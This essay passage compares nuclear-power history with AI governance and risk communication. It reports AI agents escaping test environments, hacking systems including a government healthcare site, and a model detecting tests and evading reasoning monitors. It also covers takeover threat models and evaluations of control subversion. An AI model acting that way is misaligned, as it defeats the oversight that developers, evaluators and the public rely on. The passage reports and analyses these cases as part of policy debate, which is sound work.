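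Bhardwaj recommends that AI companies regulate themselves, as the nuclear industry learned to do. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. This precedent is only partly encouraging, because the utilities acted after the accident, when the government was also tightening its own rules. It shows that competitors can police each other after an accident, but not that they will start early enough to prevent one.

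In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also connects safety with trust. It argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. AI agents have broken out of test environments, bypassed safeguards and accessed government systems. Bhardwaj mentions one that hacked an Australian government healthcare website.

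### Being ready when an accident happens

Some people who want stricter rules for AI see a warning shot, an accident that is visible and harmful but not catastrophic, as their best chance of getting them. They doubt that abstract arguments will persuade voters or politicians, and they take seven points from Three Mile Island:

1. An accident can change public opinion quickly.
2. The size of an accident does not determine how much attention it gets.
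3. Earlier films and news coverage influence how people react.
4. People react more strongly if they already distrust those in charge.
5. People can be alarmed by a technology they don't understand, and sometimes are more alarmed because of it.
6. Campaigners do better with allies, such as the environmental and peace movements that joined the fight against reactors.
7. Lawmakers may respond badly to a complicated technology, and the industry may do more to fix itself.

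They conclude that campaigners should prepare proposals, find allies and use public suspicion of big technology companies. They also suggest influencing the media before an accident, for example with a realistic film or television episode about an AI takeover.

Proponents of this argument concede that one accident is weak evidence. A meltdown also seems more realistic to most people than an AI system pursuing its own goals. American politics has become more partisan since 1979, and AI companies may have more power to block new laws than the nuclear industry had.

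German history supports the advice to have proposals ready. When Fukushima frightened voters in 2011, Angela Merkel's government could go back to the 2002 phase-out law and act within months. A rule adopted after an accident can also remain in force after public alarm fades, as the American emergency-planning rule did when opponents used it against the Shoreham plant.

But having a plan is not enough. Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes an earlier opportunity that produced little. Between 1944 and 1951, leading scientists and officials proposed giving an international organisation control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The shock of the atomic bomb led people to take these proposals seriously, but the Soviet Union rejected the American version, the Baruch Plan, as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

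*UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules* (Stan, 2026) reports that Yvette Cooper, the British foreign secretary, has warned against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting. Even Hiroshima did not lead quickly to international rules. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), points out that governments took more than a decade to create the agency, the first international nuclear authority. She thinks it too simple to say that the bombings convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

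AI may already have had its first warning shot. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, gained unauthorised access to the internet and carried out hacking. Analysts at CNAS called this "AI's warning shot" and urged Washington to respond. In November the Commons committee identified ten gaps in the rules, on matters such as compulsory incident reporting, independent checks on companies' safety claims and a power to stop dangerous systems. The nuclear record doesn't show whether an incident like this will matter much, since Americans barely noticed the partial meltdown at Fermi 1 but reacted strongly to the one at Three Mile Island.

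The advice to influence news and fiction in advance should be judged as a plan for a campaign. Its purpose is to settle how people will interpret an accident before anyone knows what went wrong. The AEC did something similar to reassure the public when it planned the comparisons in the *Reactor Safety Study* before there were any results, and the NRC later had to disown them. Campaigners who set out to frighten people could lose credibility in the same way, and they could not control what the public then demanded. The most likely result might be hasty rules that do little for safety.

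Campaigners could reply that companies also spend heavily on publicity, and that fiction can prepare people for a real danger. *The China Syndrome* showed a company playing down an accident, and the owners of Three Mile Island soon did much the same. This example is a good defence of fiction that gets the danger right, but it doesn't justify choosing fiction mainly because it will frighten people.

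### Turning down a profitable technology

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts studied nuclear power to find out whether societies can decline a valuable technology. He uses the term "resisted technological temptation" for cases where an actor could expect to gain a great deal from a technology but holds back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. If that happened with reactors, it might also happen with AI, and the claim that nobody can stop technological progress would be wrong.

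In his AI Impacts case study, Heninger estimates what the United States gave up. He starts with an American cost of $150 for each megawatt-hour of nuclear electricity, of which about 80 percent pays for construction. South Korea builds for about a quarter as much, so at its construction costs the total would be

$150 × (0.2 + 0.8/4) = $60

Coal power costs $70 to $160 by the estimates he uses, and he assumes that cheaper reactors could undercut it by $20. If a fifth of the country's 4 billion megawatt-hours a year switched from coal to nuclear power, the saving would be

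4 billion × 0.2 × $20 = $16 billion a year

Cleaner air would also save about 20,000 lives a year if the reactors replaced coal, or about 2,000 if they replaced gas.

How strong the temptation is depends on which fuel nuclear power would replace. Gas power costs $40 to $70 per megawatt-hour by the same estimates, and Heninger acknowledges that replacing it would save almost nothing, even with reactors at South Korean prices. Between 2010 and 2022, coal's share of American electricity fell from 45 to 20 percent, while gas rose from 24 to 40 percent. By 2022, building reactors would have made little money even under ideal rules. The remaining benefits were cleaner air and a more stable climate, which utilities can't charge customers for.

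In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Rick Korzekwa (2023) says the biggest reason to doubt the argument is that, while society would have gained from more reactors, it is unclear whether any company or official who could have built them would have gained enough to feel tempted.

Heninger and Cochrane both rely on Devanney's book, and both believe regulation stopped a technology that could have been cheap. Cochrane regrets this, while Heninger takes it as evidence that restraint is possible. Both arguments are weaker if, as the evidence suggests, weak demand and bad management caused much of nuclear power's decline. Heninger is unsure why American rules tightened so much. Activists may have deliberately used regulation to stop reactors, or the NRC may simply have had no incentive to help anyone build them. Korzekwa thinks incentives matter in general,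 because regulators take the blame when they approve something dangerous but get little credit for approving something useful.

Austria, Italy and Germany gave up finished plants, and these are much better examples of restraint because construction costs cannot explain the decisions. Heninger is right that voters and politicians can turn down a working technology even when they lose a lot by doing so. But each country decided only for itself, and others kept building.

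Heninger goes further in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, which disputes the claim by several writers on AI that a long halt to its development would require a worldwide police state or leave humanity to die of some other cause. He suggests that a person told in 1978 that no new American reactor would be built until 2023 might have predicted a nuclear war or an economic collapse. Instead, the NRC tightened its rules, reactors became uneconomical, and the rest of the economy kept growing.

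Heninger also thinks that strict rules in a leading country can slow a technology everywhere, because clusters of expertise are hard to rebuild elsewhere. China's experimental molten-salt reactor is based on one that ran at Oak Ridge from 1965 to 1969, and its new pebble-bed plant is based on a German reactor that started in 1967. These examples give the claim some support, but utilities also had commercial reasons to stay with proven designs. Korzekwa adds that a slowdown can reinforce itself, since an industry that builds fewer plants learns less about building them cheaply.

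Heninger accepts that AI is in some ways harder to restrain than earlier technologies, because researchers can work from anywhere and anyone who obtains a finished system can copy it. He thinks regulators could still control the specialised hardware, because only a few companies can make it. In most of his historical examples the restraint lasted about 50 years, and he doesn't claim that they show how to stop a technology for a thousand years.

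A commenter on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replied that politicians would find AI much harder to give up than nuclear power, because a company can train and release a system within a year and might recover its costs a few years later. A reactor can take a decade to build before it earns anything. The nuclear record can't settle this objection. Most of the American reactors that utilities gave up no longer looked like good investments, so those decisions are weak evidence of how a country would behave if the profits were large and quick.

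### Whether to make the comparison at all

Most writing that compares AI with nuclear technology is not about power plants. Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and found 43. She sorted them into four groups: the early development of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety regulation. The first three are mainly about the bomb and attempts to control it.

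Some of that work is still relevant to how openly to discuss danger. Before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep their fission research secret, with limited or ambiguous success, according to a study by Katja Grace that Hatz reviews. Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got past even the security of the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy can also worsen an organisation's own decisions and destroy the trust that rivals need to cooperate.

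Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also harder to detect, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that comparing two very different technologies can still be useful. The comparison can supply concepts, such as deterrence, make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and show which policies would fail for AI because of those differences.

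This is a good reason to use nuclear history as a source of ideas, but not as proof. If similarities and differences both count as useful, almost any comparison will qualify. Hatz's selection of works also favours the comparison, because she left out those that discuss it without making recommendations or examining a nuclear case closely. The four lessons about nuclear power go further than she does, since each is a prediction about AI.

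Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, worries about how comparing AI with nuclear weapons affects policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons wants the government to have time to deal with the dangers, which is hard in a race. She does find one parallel helpful, which is that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a system that other people might use to harm millions.

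Other critics, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), judged the two technologies "more different than alike" and advised governments to agree on norms of responsible behaviour, such as limits on the use of AI in influence operations, instead of trying to lock down AI development. Röhrlich objects to simple comparisons from either side. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay, although people sometimes say that this line is clear for nuclear technology and not for AI. Governments adopted the safeguards they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. She also notes that President Eisenhower's proposal for the IAEA was partly an attempt to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its dangers. An AI company that asks for a similar agency could have the same motive.

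Heidy Khlaaf (2023), in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, argues that AI companies invoke nuclear danger when they describe their technology but resist the kind of rules that nuclear plants have to follow. She also objected that their warnings relied on an unproven risk that language models would soon lead to artificial general intelligence. That objection is weaker now that the Commons committee finds the most capable models advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage their risks. Her complaint about rules does not depend on it, because if the companies believe their own warnings, they have more reason to accept strict regulation.

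The accusation does not fit everyone who has worked in the industry. In October 2026 a former safety lead at OpenAI called for AI to be regulated like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before each release (Chen 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

Regulating AI as reactors are regulated would require someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) point out that Cold War risk studies helped set the limits engineers still use for dangerous systems. No international effort has agreed on such limits for AI, and Khlaaf and West want the public to have a say in setting them.

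Guerra and Khlaaf report that some AI companies are investing in the nuclear suppliers they hope to buy electricity from, and that Microsoft and others are promoting language models to draft the documents regulators use to license plants. Guerra and Khlaaf object that engineers work out whether a plant is safe partly by drafting those documents, so a faster draft could leave the most important work undone.

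## What carries over to communicating AI risk

People who advise companies and governments on how to talk about danger drew their own lessons from nuclear power about how to warn people without misleading them or losing their trust. Most of these lessons hold whether or not regulation killed the industry.

### What practitioners learned

Baruch Fischhoff, one of the psychologists who asked Oregonians to rate thirty hazards in 1978, spent much of the next two decades studying how experts explain risks to the public. Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, sorted their efforts into stages. At each stage, an organisation believes that one more thing is all it has to do:

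| "All we have to do is..." | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|
| get the numbers right | If the risk becomes an issue later, people wonder why nobody mentioned it |
| tell them the numbers | Raw figures confuse people, and suspicious listeners adjust them for bias |
| explain what we mean by the numbers | People used to confident experts can mistake stated uncertainty for evasion |
| show them that they've accepted similar risks | People also weigh benefits, and promoters pick comparisons that suit them |
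| show them that it's a good deal for them | The same deal can look good or bad depending on its wording |
| treat them nice | Smooth delivery makes a poor message look worse |
| make them partners | People may learn of problems they had never imagined |

The last stage is "all of the above", because each strategy builds on the earlier ones. The AEC's history fits the early stages well. It withheld its 1965 accident estimates, and the summary of the *Reactor Safety Study* compared reactor accidents with meteorites. Fischhoff mentions a guide for chemical plant managers that repeatedly warned them, in capitals, that such comparisons could severely damage their credibility.

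Treating people as partners means asking them early, while their answers can still change the analysis. They may know things the experts don't, such as whether their neighbours would follow an evacuation plan. Fischhoff doesn't expect this to end disputes, but hopes for "fewer, but better conflicts". He thinks trying to end them all would be wrong, because some people are getting a bad deal. He also calls his history speculative and admits that researchers can't easily study the cases where early communication worked, because nothing dramatic happened.

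Peter Sandman, later a risk communication consultant, went to Three Mile Island in 1979 as a young professor. In *Tell It Like It Is*, Sandman (2006) argues that the real failure there was communication. Jack Herbein, the engineer who managed the accident for Metropolitan Edison, told Sandman he had ignored his own press specialist because "PR isn't a real field". The company announced in a news release that the plant was "cooling according to design" while its staff were struggling to control it. The press director later explained that the statement was true because engineers design plants to survive accidents. Pell (2020), in *Three Mile Island and lessons in crisis communication*, also blames the company's blunders for creating mistrust and letting misinformation spread.

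Sandman's main rule is to err on the alarming side, so that later news is likely to be better than people feared. His model is Pennsylvania's health department, which worried that radioactive iodine would get into milk. Over two weeks it said first that there would probably be iodine in the milk, then that there might be, and then that there didn't seem to be any. When it finally declared the milk safe, almost everyone believed it, and dairy sales soon recovered.

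This rule can conflict with honesty. Suppose that officials think there is a 30 percent chance of iodine in the milk, and that a test will settle the question. Their estimate will then go to either 100 percent or zero, and on average it will be

0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 0% = 30%

An estimate isn't honest if its author expects, on average, to lower it. If the officials announce 60 percent so that the news will probably improve, they are stating a higher probability than they believe. They can instead give the honest number along with cautious advice, such as not to drink fresh milk until the results are in. Even cautious advice can do harm, as the evacuation around Fukushima did.

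Sandman points out that he sells training in risk communication, and his lessons come mostly from one accident, but some of his evidence is specific. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the accident, found that 60 percent of the clearly slanted passages in the news were reassuring, as were 73 percent of the clearly slanted passages on technical matters. Engineers told each other on the telephone that it looked as if they had "a load of core damage", but they told reporters the same thing in such technical language that nobody understood.

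### When the developer gives the warning

The AEC mostly reassured people about reactors, whereas some AI companies publish warnings about AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, called for the industry to slow down (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). One reason was that AI systems were increasingly building their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was that OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment in July and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

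Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that democratic countries and their companies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he outlined principles for a law, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He still opposed a pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable.

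The closest nuclear precedent is Alvin Weinberg's "Faustian bargain", which opponents of reactors quoted as a confession. Something similar happened to Amodei after he published his essay. *‘Hit the Brakes’* (Conley, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders replied that someone racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator, and called for a pause. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties for companies. He also complained that AI developers behave like "a priesthood speaking Latin", which resembles Sandman's complaint about nuclear engineers. President Trump had dismissed the industry's warnings the day before the essay appeared, saying, "It's going to be fine." None of these reactions shows whether the essay made the wider public trust Anthropic more or less.

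Some critics think such warnings are self-serving. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he says but argues that every proposal in the plan would benefit Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) rejects the suspicion that the warnings are a marketing trick or a way to get rivals banned. He points out that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and that many researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried. Others left the companies and gave up money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

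How much a listener should learn from a warning depends on whether the speaker would have given it anyway. Take someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is seriously dangerous. Suppose that a company would warn the public 90 percent of the time if the danger were real, and 45 percent of the time if it were not, because warnings also attract attention. After hearing the warning, her estimate should be

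(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.45) ≈ 18%

If false warnings cost companies so much that they would issue them only 9 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 53 percent. This is why a resignation that costs someone a fortune is better evidence than an essay by a chief executive whose company is thriving. By the same reasoning, the AEC's reassurances carried almost no information, because people expected the agency to offer reassurance no matter what it knew.

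Sincere developers can still misjudge the risks. The AEC's officials were mostly sincere, yet they tended to believe the results that suited them. An AI developer has less reason than the AEC to deny that its technology is dangerous, but it has an obvious reason to believe that the danger is manageable and that it is the right company to manage it. Amodei writes that with the right choices the risks can be made "very small". Outsiders should examine that claim as closely as they would have examined one about a reactor's emergency cooling.

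Companies could also show how seriously they take a danger by agreeing to pay for any harm it causes. The Price-Anderson Act, which capped the nuclear industry's liability, led people to ask why firms that called an accident unlikely would not bear its cost. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless recommends the Act as a model for AI, arguing that companies would accept strict safety documentation and federal certification in return for a cap. The bargain might work as regulation, but a company that warned of catastrophe while asking for limited liability would invite the same question the utilities faced.

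### Probabilities without a fault tree

People who warn about AI often give a personal probability of disaster. Alexander collects several:

| Source of estimate | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern AI | 10% to 50% | AI destroys humanity |
| Paul Christiano, former OpenAI researcher | 50% | "Doom" shortly after AI reaches human level |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, former OpenAI researcher | About 80% | AI kills everyone |
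| More than half of 1,580 AI researchers surveyed in 2024 | At least 10% | Extinction, or permanent and severe loss of human control |

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, says he isn't worried. He runs an AI company valued at $3 billion, so people who play down the risk can have a financial interest, just as those who warn about it can. Most of the researchers in the survey were academics, which makes a commercial motive unlikely, although worried researchers may have been more willing to answer.

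These figures look like the core-melt estimate in the *Reactor Safety Study*, but they come from a different process. Norman Rasmussen's team combined records of how often pumps, valves and people fail. Nobody has comparable records for the steps that might lead to an AI catastrophe, so a forecaster has to judge each one. Suppose that a catastrophe needs five things to happen in turn. Someone who gives each step an even chance, once the previous one has happened, gets

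0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

while someone who thinks each is 90 percent likely gets

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

Two well-informed people can therefore disagree by a factor of 19 without either making an arithmetic mistake. A third person might divide the story into different steps and get another answer.

Experience can't yet narrow the range. Chatbots came into wide use about four years ago, and no AI system has caused a catastrophe on this scale. If the yearly chance *p* had been constant, the highest value that this record leaves plausible by the usual 95 percent standard would satisfy

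(1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 53%

Four years without an AI catastrophe rule out only an enormous risk, and they are weak evidence about next year because the systems keep changing. The record also could not include the worst outcome, because nobody would be left to record it. Reactor engineers could check their estimates against hundreds of reactor-years of operation, and the Lewis panel still concluded that they had greatly understated the uncertainty.

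Amodei objects to treating the danger as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. A probability is hard to interpret unless its author says what precautions it assumes. Christiano's figure also depends on AI reaching human level, a condition that can easily be lost in a headline. Gofman and Tamplin's figure of 32,000 deaths a year could similarly mislead people who missed its assumption about the dose.

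The personal estimates still have value. When most researchers in a field put the chance of permanent disaster at 10 percent or more, they are saying they can't rule it out, which is important information about a product on sale. But a speaker who gives the figure should call it a judgement, specify the event it refers to, and say what would raise or lower it. Fischhoff would add that a number is worth explaining only if it affects a decision. He cites a study of neck artery surgery in which only a few of the many possible side effects made a practical difference to whether a patient should have the operation.

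The most useful product of the *Reactor Safety Study* was its list of weak points, such as small leaks and human error. AI developers could produce a similar list without estimating an overall probability. Kierans and colleagues concede that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a meltdown. They suggest borrowing safety cases from nuclear regulation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Outsiders can challenge it step by step, which they can't do with one person's probability estimate.

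### What companies disclose

When AI developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes how they tested it and what they found, including some unflattering findings. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested and was sometimes better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The AEC also published unflattering findings, including a worst-case estimate of 3,400 deaths. It lost trust mainly because it withheld other information and because summaries left out the uncertainty.

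Since October 2026 some AI companies have gone further and let outsiders examine unpublished information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. The company said it couldn't publish everything about its safety work because some details would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. Outsiders would study the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

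The first results show both the value and the limits of this arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR had kept the right to tell readers about the redactions and how much its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

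The House of Commons committee that examined gaps in AI rules asked about the redactions. On 4 December, Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give it the missing material. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. The AEC similarly refused to give Senator Mike Gravel its draft accident study. Anthropic's refusal is easier to defend because an independent group has read the evidence and the public knows that something is missing. But the committee still has to take METR's word for conclusions that matter to its work, and White did not offer it a confidential reading in the letter.

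Outside access can also expose differences between a company's private and public statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. By Brinsa's account, the private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, and added that a speedup above twofold was plausible. The public statement matched the company's best estimate, so this fault is much smaller than the omissions in the summary of the *Reactor Safety Study*, but it is of the same kind because the uncertainty appeared only in the version that few people could read.

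OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's offer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Another, Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised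 the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but agreed that the company had not kept Altman's promise. A company would probably lose less trust if it made a smaller promise and kept it.

Karpf doubts that any voluntary scheme can work. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit them because the law requires it and the fines are large. He expects poorly paid evaluators to end up applying for jobs at the companies they assess, and compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. OpenAI's rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods may help with evaluators moving to those companies, but they can't give an evaluator the power to stop a release. The nuclear record supports Karpf on this point. The AEC's safety advisers knew a great deal about emergency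 cooling, but the commissioners could stop them from sending a letter about it.

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, from the Associated Press, reported that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026. The company called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. All three feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

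Nobody outside the company can tell from these statements which account is right. A company can have good reasons to protect secrets even from well-meaning people. But if staff don't know which conversations with an evaluator are allowed, they will probably say less, and the evaluator may never learn what it missed. Clear written rules, agreed in advance, would protect both sides better than arguing afterwards about what someone was allowed to say.

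### What people think, and what warnings do to them

In surveys of hazards, people rated nuclear power the most dreaded and least controllable. Researchers have begun to ask similar questions about AI. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Philipp Brauner and colleagues (2024) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to judge 71 possible effects of AI, in areas from health care to war. The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. When judging a development overall, the public gave risk about half the weight they gave benefit, and the experts gave risk about a third of the weight they gave benefit.

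This resembles the old gap between experts and lay people over reactors, but the survey did not use the scales for dread, control or catastrophe, so it can't show whether people fear AI the way they feared nuclear power. It does suggest that benefits matter a great deal to people, so Fischhoff's fifth stage, showing them what they would gain, may be more promising for AI than it was for reactors, which produced the same electricity as coal plants.

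Americans have become wary of AI even though many of them use it. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent said too slowly. Answers about nuclear power used to shift by as much as 40 points with the wording, so a single poll proves little. But *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive answers in all of them. It also cites a September poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. "Somewhat concerned" covers everyone from the mildly uneasy to the nearly convinced, so the figure shows that the idea is familiar but doesn't show that most people expect it to happen.

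*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms that AI already does, such as discrimination and misinformation. The experiments tested the view, held by some critics of the industry, that talk of extinction distracts people from these present harms. The participants, 10,800 altogether, saw news headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. They were more concerned about present harms to begin with.

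The experiments address one version of the distraction argument. They measured what people said soon after reading headlines, and a person can easily add a new worry and keep the old ones. Lawmakers and newspapers have limited time and space, so one subject can crowd out another even if readers care about both. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) makes an argument of this second kind. It compares texts by an institute that fears human extinction, by Marc Andreessen, and by researchers concerned with present injustice, and argues that each narrows the policies people consider by making strict global control, no regulation or outright refusal, respectively, seem like the only sensible response. The study covers one text from each camp and does not trace any effect on a law, so its conclusion is only a plausible hypothesis.

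The results also offer some support for Allan Mazur's view that attention to a danger raises concern about it. They don't show what happens over years or when people feel they can do nothing. At Three Mile Island, officials left potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid, in a warehouse because they feared handing it out would cause alarm. Sandman thinks people cope better with danger when they have something to do. Most warnings about AI catastrophe are addressed to companies and governments and give ordinary readers no comparable way to protect themselves.

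### Votes on data centres

National opinion on nuclear power mattered less than local opinion, because the neighbours of a proposed reactor could delay it. The huge data centres that companies are now building to run AI have neighbours too. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states that would restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reported that they sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* found one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota.

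The objections were mostly to higher electricity bills, heavy water use and air pollution. These are ordinary complaints about a large industrial site, so the results aren't evidence that warnings about runaway AI persuaded anyone. The votes also don't represent the whole country, since a town is unlikely to hold one unless somebody there already objects. Still, data centres have done worse at the polls than nuclear power did in 1976, when voters in seven states rejected restrictions on it while the movement against reactors was growing quickly. This may be because the people voting on data centres lived near the proposed sites.

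Developers could learn from British research on nuclear plants, which found that residents were more accepting where they saw local benefits and trusted the managers. A company can answer a complaint about electricity bills by paying for its own power supply, and one about water by using less. Telling residents that AI may cure diseases, or that the country has to beat China, answers neither complaint. Nuclear promoters made a similar mistake when they replied to questions about consent with figures on accident risk.

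A local veto can do less to AI than it did to nuclear power. A town that rejects a data centre can still use AI systems that run elsewhere, and the company can often choose another site. But many refusals could slow the industry's growth, and national politicians can use them to push for wider restrictions. Sanders, who wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, has also called for a nationwide moratorium on building data centres. Opponents of reactors gained strength when peace campaigners and environmentalists joined forces, and people worried about their water bills might form a similar alliance with those who fear that AI could cause human extinction.

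### Where AI differs from nuclear power

Public fear is less likely to stop AI the way it closed reactors in Germany and Italy, because more than a billion people use AI, while almost nobody deals directly with a reactor. When utilities cancelled reactors, their customers still had electricity, and few missed the plants. If a popular AI system were banned, its users would lose something and notice at once.

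Direct experience also gives people some way to check what companies tell them. A user who catches a chatbot inventing facts learns something about its reliability, whatever the company says. But everyday use reveals little about rare disasters. The Oregonians who ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk expected few deaths in an ordinary year but worried about an exceptional one. With AI, people could make the opposite mistake if years of helpful answers persuade them that the systems are safe in unfamiliar situations.

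AI also spreads far faster than nuclear power did. A company can train and release a model within a year, then copy it to millions of users. In the 1970s, utilities waited an average of 33 months for permission just to start building a reactor, so opponents and regulators had years to argue about each plant. Amodei's September warning concerned the following 6 to 12 months. If the debate over AI moved at the old pace, it would end long after the systems in question had been replaced, so the slow work of making the public a partner would have to begin before a particular model exists.

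Speed has an advantage too. Developers can change a model much more cheaply than a utility can rip out pipe supports, so rules that arrive late should cause less waste than they did at half-built reactors. Frequent small failures also provide evidence while the damage is still limited. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much, but that current models can teach them a lot about what goes wrong. This argument assumes that failures in weaker systems resemble those in stronger ones. Nuclear engineers also went from small reactors to large ones, and discovered only in 1966 that a molten core might breach the containment.

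International competition complicates warnings about AI more than it did warnings about reactors. American officials in 1954 also feared falling behind the Soviet Union, but a country that later gave up nuclear power lost little to neighbours that kept it. Many people believe losing the lead in AI would be dangerous in itself. Trump has said his main worry about AI is falling behind China, and Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A reader may take the same essay as a reason both to slow down and to hurry. Sanders sees the danger differently and wants a treaty with China. Communicators can at least say how dangerous they think the technology is before they argue about who should have it.

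The largest difference may be in the worst case. One of the higher estimates of eventual deaths from Chernobyl is 60,000. That would be a terrible loss, but the world survived the accident, investigated it and changed how it ran reactors. If some of the warnings about AI are right, the worst accident could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people. Suppose that a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The chance of at least one in 50 years is

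1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

If society can recover from a disaster, a 39 percent chance of it happening within half a century means a fair chance of one bad year, but if recovery is impossible, it means the same chance of losing everything that would have come afterwards.

This weakens the approach that finally worked for the nuclear industry, earning trust through decades of good operation. A long safe record can reassure people about frequent, minor failures, but a single irreversible failure would come too late for anyone to correct their estimate of the risk. Liability has the same weakness. The journalist David Sirota argued, in a post that Conley quotes, that the threat would largely end if executives were financially and criminally liable for any mass destruction. Such liability could make them more careful about accidents that victims and courts survive, but no court would be left to enforce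 it after human extinction.

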